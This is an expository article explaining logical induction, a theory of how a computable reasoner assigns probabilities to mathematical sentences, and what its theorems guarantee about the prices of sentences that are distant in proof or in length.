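# What logical induction guarantees about distant sentences, and where the guarantees stop

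## Logical induction and the ways a sentence can be distant

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that gives every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1 and revises these numbers as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). They defined logical inductors, gave an algorithm that meets the definition, and proved many properties that every logical inductor has. They also called their account "ultimately impractical" because the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and its properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear.

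Some of these properties concern sentences far beyond any proof available at the time. How much the properties guarantee depends on the exact definitions.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

A person can know exactly which program a computer runs and still not know what it will print. They may not know the input, such as the result of a coin toss nobody watched. This uncertainty is *empirical*, and only an observation can remove it. Or they may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the output, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Their uncertainty is then *logical*, and more computation removes it without any new observation.

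Probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin toss but not about a digit of π. Let φ stand for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and φ probability 0. A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore assign φ the correct probability, 0 or 1, before computing the digit. Most people without a table of digits would choose 10 per cent, which violates these laws. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

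An obvious repair is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone proves that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. This removes the contradiction, but the whole problem is what probability to assign φ before the relevant proofs are found, and the repair leaves that open.

A similar problem arises in betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that loses money however things turn out, which is called a Dutch book. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that a bookmaker can make one from a single logical fact that the other party doesn't know. Someone who has computed the 87,653rd digit, for example, can take a sure profit from someone who quotes 10 per cent on it. A reasoner would therefore have to know all of logic to be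 safe from every Dutch book. Logical induction sets a weaker standard. The reasoner may lose a great many such bets, as long as no betting strategy with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited sum.

### Deductive process, market and trader

Logical induction runs in steps called days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day allows more computing than the one before.

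Proofs come from a *deductive process*, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3, …, each containing the one before. The standard example takes D_n to be all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters therefore appears on day one million. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Both processes are slow, and the reasoner's task is to predict what they will prove.

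The reasoner's beliefs take the form of a *market*. On each day n the market gives every sentence φ a *price* P_n(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1, and some program must be able to compute these prices. P_n(φ) is the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares of φ on day n at 75 cents, and one can read the price as a probability of 75 per cent. This definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible. A market may price every sentence at 0.5 for ever, or price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents on a day when it prices ψ at 1 cent, although the first can't be true without the second.

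Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in column by column. They insist that the entries be written down, so that the spreadsheet records what the reasoner has already worked out and not what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know the rule for when "1+1+…+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when shown a line of about sixteen ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same theory, describes a day's prices as a list of sentences with a number beside each; a sentence that is not on the list has price 0. If the list is finite, all but finitely many sentences have price 0 that day, including infinitely many theorems.

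A *trader* is a strategy for trading against the market, with one rule for each day. The rule for day n takes the prices through day n and returns an order, such as to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ. At prices of 40 and 30 cents, this order costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. A trader may sell shares that it doesn't own, and the market always takes the other side at the listed price. Even simple rules can exploit inconsistent prices. One example in the 2016 paper compares the price of φ on day 5 with that of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive in proportion to the gap.

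The theory considers only traders for which a program can write out the rule for day n within a fixed polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n¹⁰. The market's prices need only be computable, however long the computation takes. Polynomial time is a convenient limit for the traders. A stricter limit, say on the order of n² steps, would give inductors that run faster but detect fewer patterns.

### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

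An example shows why traders face one further restriction. Let χ be the sentence "my price is below 50 cents", where "my price" means the market's price for χ that day. If the market sets 40 cents, χ is true, the share pays $1, and every buyer gains 60 cents. If it sets 50 cents or more, χ is false and every seller gains the full price. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise therefore trades at every price and always profits.

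The theory forbids this trader because its order jumps. Orders must depend *continuously* on prices, so that a very small change in price makes only a very small change in the order. A permitted trader can come close. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and shift evenly from buying to selling in between. But then it orders nothing at exactly 50 cents, and the market can set that price. In general, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it orders nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe the restriction as a limit on traders' precision, since they can read prices only to finite precision. The restriction limits traders only slightly, because they can make the slope between buying and selling as steep as they like, and it is what allows an algorithm to find prices they cannot exploit.

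### Exploitation and the criterion

Deciding whether a trader beats the market requires valuing its holdings while many of the sentences it has bet on are still undecided. The theory does this using *worlds*, which assign true or false to every sentence. On day n it admits every world that makes the sentences in D_n true and respects "and", "or" and "not". This test is weak enough that the 87,653rd digit of π can be both a 7 and an 8 in the same world, until the deductive process produces a sentence that rules this out. A stricter test would be of no use, because no limited reasoner can check a whole world for hidden contradictions.

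On day n, the trader's net worth in an admissible world is the cash it has received, minus the cash it has spent, plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader *exploits* the market if these net worths, taken over all days n and all worlds admissible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

The 2016 paper illustrates this with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 every day and a trader who buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, then by the end of day 99 the trader has paid $49.50 for 99 shares, which are worth nothing in the worst admissible world. The proof rules out every world in which "1+1=2" is false, so on day 100 the trader holds 100 shares worth $1 each, for which it paid $50. From then on it pays 50 cents a day for a share worth $1, and its total profit rises from $50 on day 100 to $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net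 worth never falls below −$49.50 and grows without limit.

The date of the proof hardly affects this result. If the proof had come on day one million, the low point would have been about half a million dollars lower, but the conclusion would have been the same. If the market instead keeps the price at 0.5 for a million days and then moves it to 1 permanently, this trader makes at most $500,000 in total. Because that gain is finite, the trader does not exploit the market.

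A trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process has produced "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every admissible world, so the twenty shares are worth at least $10, even though no proof will ever show which sentence is true. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. Traders can therefore exploit the prices of sentences that no proof will settle, at least through those sentences' relations to others.

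Slow proofs, however, can keep a trader from exploiting the market even if every purchase it makes eventually pays off. Suppose it spends 50 cents each day on a new true sentence, and the proofs fall further and further behind the purchases. On any given day, almost all its shares are still unsettled. As long as some admissible world makes all of those sentences false, the trader's worst-case net worth keeps falling. Exploitation requires a lower bound on that net worth, and here there is none.

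A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*, and a computable one exists for every deductive process. We can expect the criterion to produce good reasoning because any quick method of spotting a pattern in logic can serve as a trading strategy. If prices kept failing to reflect the pattern, a trader using the method could win without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect it.

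### Sequences of sentences and the main diagonal

Most of the theorems concern sequences of sentences. A sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is *efficiently computable*, or e.c., if a program that receives n can write down φ_n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The program doesn't have to determine whether the sentence is true. For example, writing "f(3) > 4" requires spelling out the definition of the function f but not computing f(3), which might take longer than the age of the universe. Likewise, "program m_n halts on input x_n" gives an e.c. sequence whenever one can quickly write out the source code and the input, no matter how long the programs run.

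To buy φ_n on day n, a trader must write φ_n in its order, and it has only polynomially many steps to do so. It can do this if the sequence is efficiently computable (e.c.), because computing φ_n then takes only polynomially many steps too.

When the spreadsheet's rows for φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … are put in that order, the cells where the n-th sentence meets the n-th day form the *main diagonal*, which holds the prices P_1(φ_1), P_2(φ_2), P_3(φ_3), …. Suppose the right value for φ_n is p_n, where p_1, p_2, … is an e.c. sequence of rational numbers. The market assigns these values *in a timely manner* if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N after which P_n(φ_n) always lies within ε of p_n. The phrase can mislead, because nothing limits how large N may be, and a market that prices the first trillion sentences badly and the rest well still qualifies.

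Garrabrant and colleagues admit that looking at the n-th sentence on the n-th day is a rather arbitrary choice, but they show that it hardly matters. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is e.c., then so are the sequence that keeps only every second member and the sequence that keeps only the members whose index is a square. A theorem about the price of φ_n on day n for every e.c. sequence therefore also covers the price on day n of φ_{2n}, of φ_{n²}, or of the sentence at any other index that grows polynomially in n.

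### Distance in proof and distance in length

A sentence can be out of reach on day n for two quite different reasons.

The first kind of distance appears in an example the paper uses often, "the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, a computable function that eventually outgrows anything one can build from a fixed number of nested powers. In its common two-argument form, Ack(3,3) is 61, while Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, a number with too many digits for anyone to write out. The sentence lengthens only by the extra digits of n as n grows, so the sequence is e.c., and a trader can buy or sell the n-th sentence on day n. Each sentence is also decidable, since a program that computes digits of π would eventually reach the right one. But unless there is some shortcut to those digits, the deductive process will take vastly more than n days to settle the n-th sentence.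 Such a sentence is *distant in proof*, meaning that one can write it down by day n, but its proof or refutation comes much later, or never if the axioms don't decide it.

The other reason is length. Take the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even" with 2^n ones, which is obviously true for every n. It has more than 2^n symbols, each symbol takes at least one step to write, and 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. A trader allowed n¹⁰ steps on day n could write 2^n symbols on day 58, but not on day 59 or any later day. Such sentences are *distant in length*. No polynomial-time trader can keep naming the nth sentence in its orders on day n, so none can keep correcting its price that day, even when the mistake is obvious.

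Length here is a property of the written sentence, not of the fact it expresses. "2^n is even" states the same fact in a few symbols, and traders can easily trade on it on day n. But it is a separate sentence in the market with its own price, and the two prices may differ on day n.

Both kinds of distance also depend on the day. The sentences "1+1+…+1 is even" with one, two, three and more ones form an e.c. sequence, in which the sentence with 2^n ones is member number 2^n and comes up on the main diagonal on day 2^n. Under the standard deductive process, its proof can't arrive before then either, because a proof contains the sentence it proves and so has more than 2^n characters. Traders can name the Ackermann sentences from the start, however, and only the proofs take a long time to arrive. Until they do, the prices have to come from something other than deduction, and the theorems about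 logical inductors are mostly about what these prices will be.

The guarantees answer two questions. The first is where the prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), … of a fixed sentence φ, such as "the Ack(5,5)-th digit of π is a 7", end up as the days pass. The second is where the prices P_n(φ_n) on the main diagonal go as n grows, with the sentence and the day advancing together. Both questions are about infinite sequences of prices, not the price of a given sentence on a given day. The definition of exploitation suggests why. Every order is for a finite number of shares, so a bad price on a single day loses the market a finite sum, and finite losses never amount to exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23 alone, which leaves a logical inductor still a logical inductor.

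## What is guaranteed about a single sentence in the limit

The simplest theorems concern the price of one fixed sentence over time. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually lists every theorem. The length of the sentence doesn't matter here, because the polynomial limit only restricts how fast a trader's running time grows with the day n. The trader's program can therefore contain the whole sentence as fixed text, even if the sentence has 2^100 ones. The proof may still be far off, but the theorems hold whether it comes tomorrow, after Ack(5,5) days or never.

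### Why prices settle

Garrabrant and colleagues' Convergence theorem states that a logical inductor's prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), … for any sentence φ approach a single number, the limiting belief P_∞(φ). The proof uses a trader that would profit if the price kept swinging. Suppose the price of φ forever alternated between 0.4 or less and 0.6 or more. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, earning at least 20 cents per swing. Because the trader never holds more than one share, its net worth never falls below −40 cents even in the worst admissible world, while five million swings would earn it at least $1 million. It would exploit the market, which is impossible against a logical inductor, so the price can make only finitely many such swings.

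The trader only has to wait for the swings, not predict them. It can keep its orders continuous by spreading each one over a two-cent range of prices, and it still earns at least 16 cents per swing. The same argument works for any two prices, such as 0.5001 and 0.5002, with a separate trader for each pair. The sentence's price therefore crosses each such gap only finitely many times, which means it converges to a limit.

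This argument does not determine when the last swing happens. A market could swing between 0.4 and 0.6 a million times, lose $200,000 to this trader, then settle down and still be a logical inductor. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a price that has stayed near 0.6 for a billion days may still move.

### Coherence of the limiting beliefs

The limiting beliefs of different sentences also fit together. By the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Limit Coherence, they meet three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

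- If the axioms prove φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, meaning that they prove "not φ", then P_∞(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

Each condition has its own trader. The one that bought "1+1=2" every day shows why the price of a theorem can't settle below 1, and one that sells a refuted sentence every day shows why its price can't settle above 0. For the condition on sums, suppose that φ and ψ exclude each other and that their prices settle at 0.3 and 0.4, while "φ or ψ" settles at 0.8. Once the deductive process has established the exclusion, a trader sells a share of "φ or ψ" for 80 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents in total. In every admissible world, the two shares it bought pay exactly what it owes on the one it sold, so it keeps the 10 cents, and it repeats the trade the next day.

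Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that numbers that meet these conditions form a probability distribution over worlds, where each world settles every sentence as true or false, consistently with the axioms. The usual laws of probability therefore hold, so if φ provably implies ψ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ P_∞(ψ), even when the axioms decide neither sentence.

Limit Coherence guarantees only that the price of "the Ack(5,5)-th digit of π is a 7" converges to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. A procedure that prices every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof, and at 1 from then on, achieves the same. But this procedure violates Limit Coherence on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. If φ is such a sentence, the procedure prices both φ and "not φ" at 0 forever, while the price of the theorem "φ or not φ" converges to 1. Limit Coherence requires the first two limits to sum to the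 third, so it is most informative about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

Coherence in the limit also places no constraint on a reasoner's beliefs on any finite day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that is certain both that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until the reasoner finishes running the program, and that can still be coherent in the limit. They add that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit, and that the advantage of logical inductors lies in what they do before proofs are available.

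### Sentences that the axioms leave open

Coherence alone would allow an undecidable sentence to have a limiting probability of 0 or 1. The Non-Dogmatism theorem rules this out. If the axioms do not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0, and if they do not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1.

The trader behind the theorem starts with $1. When the price of φ falls below 50 cents, it spends half its money on one share. When the price falls below 25 cents, it spends half of the remainder on another, then half of what is left at 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it has spent 99.9 cents and holds ten shares. It can never lose more than its dollar. If the axioms do not refute φ, then on every day some admissible world makes φ true, and in that world the ten shares are worth $10. If the price converged to 0, the trader would make every purchase, and its net worth in such worlds would grow without limit. The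 limit of the price must therefore be above 0. A trader that buys "not φ" in the same way keeps the price of an unprovable φ from converging to 1.

If the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ, this trader's shares never pay out, and its gains exist only in worlds that the proofs have not ruled out.

Non-Dogmatism resembles Cromwell's rule, the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The usual reason for the rule is that someone who updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor can move away from them, and it may break the rule on any given day. It could be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, as long as it does not stay certain forever.

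A guarantee about each sentence separately does not stop a reasoner from giving probability 0 to a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard set theory ZFC. Suppose a reasoner starts from pure logic, which leaves the meaning of the symbol "∈" open, and gives each axiom of ZFC an independent probability of one half. The first twenty axioms together then have a probability of about one in a million, and all of them together have probability 0.

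The theorem of Uniform Non-Dogmatism prevents this. For any list of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … that a program can generate and that are jointly consistent with the axioms, there is a single ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. For example, if ZFC is consistent and φ_n is the conjunction of its first n axioms, the worlds that satisfy all of ZFC have probability at least ε. Axioms can therefore be added later. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if one starts with an inductor over an empty theory and conditions each day's prices on a growing list of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the result is an inductor over Peano arithmetic.

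### How low the floor is

Non-Dogmatism guarantees a positive limit without giving its size. The Occam Bounds supply a figure that depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the prefix complexity of φ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed universal computer. There is a constant C > 0, the same for all sentences, such that

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) whenever the axioms do not refute φ, and

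P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) whenever they do not prove it.

For a sentence with a complexity of 100 bits, the floor is C × 2^(−100), or about C × 8 × 10^(−31), and the theorem does not give the value of C. A hundred bits is very little, about the storage needed for twelve typed characters, and every ten further bits divide the floor by about a thousand. An inductor may therefore assign a limiting probability very close to 0 or 1 to a sentence that its axioms neither prove nor disprove.

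This floor applies only to the limit, so the price of φ on any given day may be 0. Because the price converges, it eventually stays above half the floor, but none of these theorems gives the day when this begins.

For some sentences, Uniform Non-Dogmatism gives a much higher floor than the Occam bound does. A program that prints "the first n axioms of ZFC all hold" needs to contain little more than the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits for most n. The Occam floor therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while Uniform Non-Dogmatism keeps the probabilities of all these sentences above the same ε.

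### Different inductors, different limits

All logical inductors over the same axioms agree in the limit on every sentence that the axioms decide. Uniform Non-Dogmatism implies that they can differ on the rest. Suppose the language contains symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … for statements that the axioms never mention, such as the results of coin tosses, and suppose that all inductors have the same limiting beliefs. Swapping two of these symbols in every sentence turns one inductor into another, so the common limit could not depend on which symbol is which. There are 184,756 ways to make ten of the first twenty symbols true and ten false. All of these would have the same limiting probability, which could be at most 1/184,756. One of them is the alternating pattern "b_1 true, b_2 false, b_3 true, …", and its probability would approach 0 as the number of symbols grows. But a program can generate the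 alternating pattern, so Uniform Non-Dogmatism keeps its probability above a fixed positive ε, however many symbols are included. Some inductors must therefore have different limiting beliefs.

The limiting belief in an undecidable sentence thus depends partly on the particular inductor. Averaging inductors is not a safe way to remove these differences, because the average may not be an inductor. The forum post *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example with two inductors over the same theory, one much stronger than the other. On certain decidable sentences, their average price is always near 3/4 when the sentence is true and near 1/4 when it is false, so a trader can tell from the price whether the sentence is true. The trader buys at 3/4 or sells at 1/4, waits for the sentence to be proved or disproved, gains about a quarter of a dollar, and starts again.

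### Universal statements that are true but unprovable

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Logicians call it a Π1 statement because it is universal and a computer can check each case. If the conjecture is true, every case is a theorem, so one might hope that a reasoner who confirms case after case would approach certainty about the whole conjecture.

Gaifman turned this hope into a condition on probabilities. Marcus Hutter and colleagues use a version of it in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). The probability of "for every x, ψ(x)" must equal the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the probabilities of all finite conjunctions "ψ(t_1) and ψ(t_2) and … and ψ(t_k)", where each t is an expression naming a particular object. If every such conjunction has probability 1, the universal statement must also have probability 1.

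Logical inductors violate this condition. Consider the statement "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has n or fewer symbols". For each n it is a theorem, because one can check the finitely many candidate proofs, so the price of every finite conjunction of these statements converges to 1. The universal statement, "Peano arithmetic is consistent", is not a theorem of Peano arithmetic, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so Non-Dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1. The limit is also above 0, since the axioms do not refute the statement. For any proof length that a program can compute, an inductor over Peano arithmetic does assign prices approaching 1 to there being no contradiction within that length, but it never becomes certain about all lengths. In the same way, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its price converges to a value below 1 however many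 cases are verified.

The missing probability belongs to structures that satisfy the axioms of Peano arithmetic but contain extra, "non-standard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, a non-standard number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, although no ordinary number does. The deductive process never produces a theorem that excludes them. Conversely, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that Gaifman's condition follows from the ordinary laws of probability once one admits only structures with the same fixed domain of objects.

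One could try dropping the half of Non-Dogmatism that causes the trouble and requiring the price of every true Π1 sentence to approach 1, whether or not the sentence is provable. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that this would create a problem for Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check the last part for any given x and y. The twin prime conjecture is one, because it amounts to "for every number N there is a pair of twin primes above N". According to the abstract in *New report*, a 2014 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a computable procedure that converges to 1 on true Π1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

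A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. The argument needs four assumptions:

- A program computes the prices, and the price of each sentence converges.
- The price of every true Π1 sentence converges to 1.
- If A provably implies B, the limit for A is no higher than the limit for B.
- The limits for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

Let δ be the sentence "for every k and every day N, the price of δ is below 1/k on some day after N". Gödel's methods let us write δ in arithmetic as a Π2 sentence.

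Suppose δ is false. Then for some k and N, the price of δ is at least 1/k on every day after N. The sentence stating this for that k and N is a true Π1 sentence, so its price converges to 1. It provably implies "not δ", so the price of "not δ" also converges to 1 and the price of δ converges to 0. This contradicts the price of δ staying at or above 1/k after day N, so δ is true. Then for every k, the price of δ is below 1/k on infinitely many days. Since the price converges, its limit is 0, even though δ is true.

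No sound theory refutes a true sentence, so a limit of 0 for δ also violates the other half of Non-Dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues summarize the result as a conflict between computability, Non-Dogmatism, confidence in true universal statements and a weak form of coherence. Logical inductors satisfy all of these except confidence in true universal statements. Hutter and colleagues kept Gaifman's condition, and their distribution has no computable approximation. Applied to every formula of arithmetic, the condition carries probability 1 from the true checkable statements to the true Π1 sentences, then to the true Π2 sentences, and so on through all of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic can describe the limit of computable prices, but by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no such formula can pick out exactly the true sentences, so that limit cannot assign probability 1 to exactly the true sentences.

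### A market frozen at its limiting prices

P_∞ is coherent and non-dogmatic, but a market that quotes it every day fails the logical induction criterion. The forum author Diffractor showed in 2018, in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, that the same is true of every constant market, meaning one that gives each sentence a price on day 1 and never changes it. Some permitted trader exploits any such market.

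The proof uses the symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … from above. There are 2^m ways to settle the first m symbols, and a sentence describes each one. Exactly one of these sentences is true, so their prices must add up to 1, or a trader could profit from the discrepancy forever. At least one of them therefore costs no more than 2^(−m). The trader goes through the sentences for m = 1, then m = 2, and so on. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and puts $1 into the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never has more than $1 at risk. By day 2,046 it has tried every sentence about the first ten symbols, and on at least one day it bought 1,024 or more shares for its dollar. In a world where that sentence is true, its net worth that day was at least $1,023. With twenty symbols the figure passes a million dollars, and it grows without bound as m increases.

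Peano arithmetic has no unused symbols of this kind, but its undecidable sentences can take their place. Diffractor's choice of sentences, built from consistency statements, did not quite work because some of those statements imply others. A comment under the post fixed this by using self-referential sentences.

The same trader doesn't succeed against a real inductor. A real inductor's prices still move, so the trader may sell a sentence for less than it paid, and these losses can add up. Diffractor concluded that the criterion was too strong, because it constrains how prices approach their limit as well as what the limit is. The post proposes two changes to the definition of exploitation that would weaken the criterion. One would ignore profits that occur only in a set of worlds with probability 0. The other would require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity, since in any one world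 this trader is usually down by its dollar and only occasionally far ahead. The comment under *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* sketches an argument that the second change would not help. A trader could buy ever longer conjunctions, spending 50 cents on the first, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third and so on, with each conjunction cheap enough that the trader gets at least one full share. If it never sold them, its wealth would grow steadily in any world where all the conjunctions are true.

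In a later online discussion, Demski called Diffractor's result puzzling but not damaging, though some readers have taken it as a reason to abandon logical induction. He described unpublished work, with most of the proof credited to Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. As Demski recalled the theorem, any single method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. He was quoting from memory and said the theorem might need further technical assumptions. He had still not written it up when a reader later asked about it.

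If Demski's recollection is right, the frozen market matters little, because its prices suit only one theory and would stay the same if the deductive process began listing the theorems of another. Demski argued that the 2016 paper should have required success with every deductive process, because prices made to fit a single process reflect advance knowledge of its theorems without showing any ability to learn them.

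## What is guaranteed about patterns of ever harder sentences

The theorems about limits allow a reasoner to wait for a proof before assigning a theorem a probability near 1. But when a fast program can generate a sequence of theorems, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the n-th theorem on day n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the wait for each proof keeps getting longer.

### Provability Induction

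Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. If the axioms prove every sentence in the sequence, P_n(φ_n) approaches 1. If the axioms refute every sentence, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result Provability Induction.

The main example in "Logical Induction" is a program, prg, that takes a whole number and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Its running time grows very fast with the input. The n-th instance of the pattern is the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each instance is a theorem, because running prg on n and recording every step proves it. Each is also quick to write, since writing it takes only the source code of prg and the number n. The price of the n-th instance on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows. If the deductive process needs until day f(n) to settle that instance,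 the market is f(n) − n days ahead of it, and f can grow as fast as any computable function.

The axioms do not prove the general statement "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input", so by Non-Dogmatism its price converges to something below 1. An inductor can eventually price the nth instance at 99.9 cents on day n, for every new n, without approaching certainty about the generalization.

Provability Induction also still holds with finitely many exceptions. Suppose prg outputs 3 on input one million and behaves as described everywhere else. If we replace the false instance with "1+1=2", the sequence again consists of theorems, so the prices on the main diagonal still approach 1. This limit doesn't prevent the market from pricing the false instance at 99 cents on day one million, just like its true neighbours.

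### The trader behind the theorem

Suppose Provability Induction failed for some e.c. sequence of theorems, and the price of φ_n on day n was 90 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader that bought a share on each of those days might fail to exploit the market, because its unsettled shares could accumulate without limit if the proofs came slowly.

The trader used in the proof avoids this by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. Its allowance each day is one share minus its holdings in unsettled sentences. If φ_n costs 90 cents or less on day n, the trader buys its full allowance of φ_n. At 95 cents or more it buys nothing, and in between it buys a proportion of the allowance, which keeps its orders continuous. Once the deductive process has proved a sentence, a share in it is worth $1 in every admissible world, and the trader can use that part of its allowance again.

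To do this, the trader must check which of its sentences the deductive process has settled, and these checks may take longer than polynomial time. On day n, it therefore runs each check for only n steps, and it treats a sentence as unsettled until a check finishes and confirms a proof. The trader may detect a proof long after the proof appears, but it eventually detects every proof and never treats an unsettled sentence as settled.

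The unsettled holdings can lose at most $1. Every settled share cost at most 95 cents and is worth $1, a gain of at least 5 cents. Because every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, the trader always recovers its allowance, and by assumption another day with a low price always follows. The settled gains therefore grow without limit while the net worth never falls below −$1, so the trader exploits the market. No polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price is 90 cents or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any price below $1. For a sequence of refutable sentences, the trader sells instead of buying.

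In the 2016 paper, this is a special case of a theorem about sequences whose truth values follow no learnable pattern.

The argument also shows how slowly the pressure on prices can build. Suppose the deductive process proves φ_n on day 2^n, the price is always 90 cents, and the trader notices every proof at once. It buys on day 1, then buys again each time the sentence it last bought is proved, on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The fifth sentence isn't proved until day 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits, and by then the trader has earned 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer trader would exploit such a market faster. Still, the proof only requires that the gains eventually exceed every bound.

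### What "in a timely manner" leaves open

Provability Induction thus guarantees that for every ε > 0 there is a day N after which the price of φ_n on day n stays within ε of 1 if the sentences are provable, or within ε of 0 if they are refutable. N may depend on the market, the sequence and ε.

The earlier example of an inductor with ruined prices on day 23 is a case of the theorem Closure under Finite Perturbations. By this theorem, an inductor is still an inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, we can set all its prices to 0 for the first billion days, but then N is at least a billion for the instances of prg and ε = 0.5. Even for one particular inductor, no program can compute a deadline that holds for all theorems.

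### Prices after day n

Provability Induction is about the price of φ_n on day n, but applying it to other sequences also tells us about later days. An e.c. sequence can list φ_n as member n + 7, or as member 2^n with "1+1=2" filling the gaps. The price of φ_n on day n + 7, or on day 2^n, must therefore approach 1 too. This leaves open whether prices might fall on scattered days that follow no such schedule.

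The theorem of *Persistence of Knowledge* rules that out. If the limiting beliefs P_∞(φ_n) approach the values p_n of an e.c. sequence as n grows, then the largest gap between P_m(φ_n) and p_n over all days m ≥ n shrinks to 0. For a sequence of theorems, this means that from some n on, the price of φ_n is above 99 cents on day n and every day after. The theorem also has one-sided versions. For example, if the limiting beliefs are at least about p_n, the prices from day n onwards do not fall far below p_n.

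Persistence of Knowledge applies only when the limiting beliefs follow a pattern that a quick program can compute. The sentences "the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7" don't seem to meet this condition. Each has a limiting probability of 0 or 1, but nobody knows a quick way to tell which.

*Preemptive Learning* has no such condition. It holds for every e.c. sequence and consists of two equations:

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n)

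lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup inf_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n)

Here "sup" is the least upper bound of the prices of φ_n from day n onwards, roughly the highest price it will have, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, roughly the lowest. By the first equation, if the price of every φ_n from some point in the sequence on will eventually rise to 10 cents or more, then for large n it is already about 10 cents or more on day n. By the second, if the price of every such φ_n will eventually fall to 10 cents or less, then for large n it is already about 10 cents or less on day n. Otherwise a trader could, for example, buy at 5 cents on day n and resell when the price reached 10.

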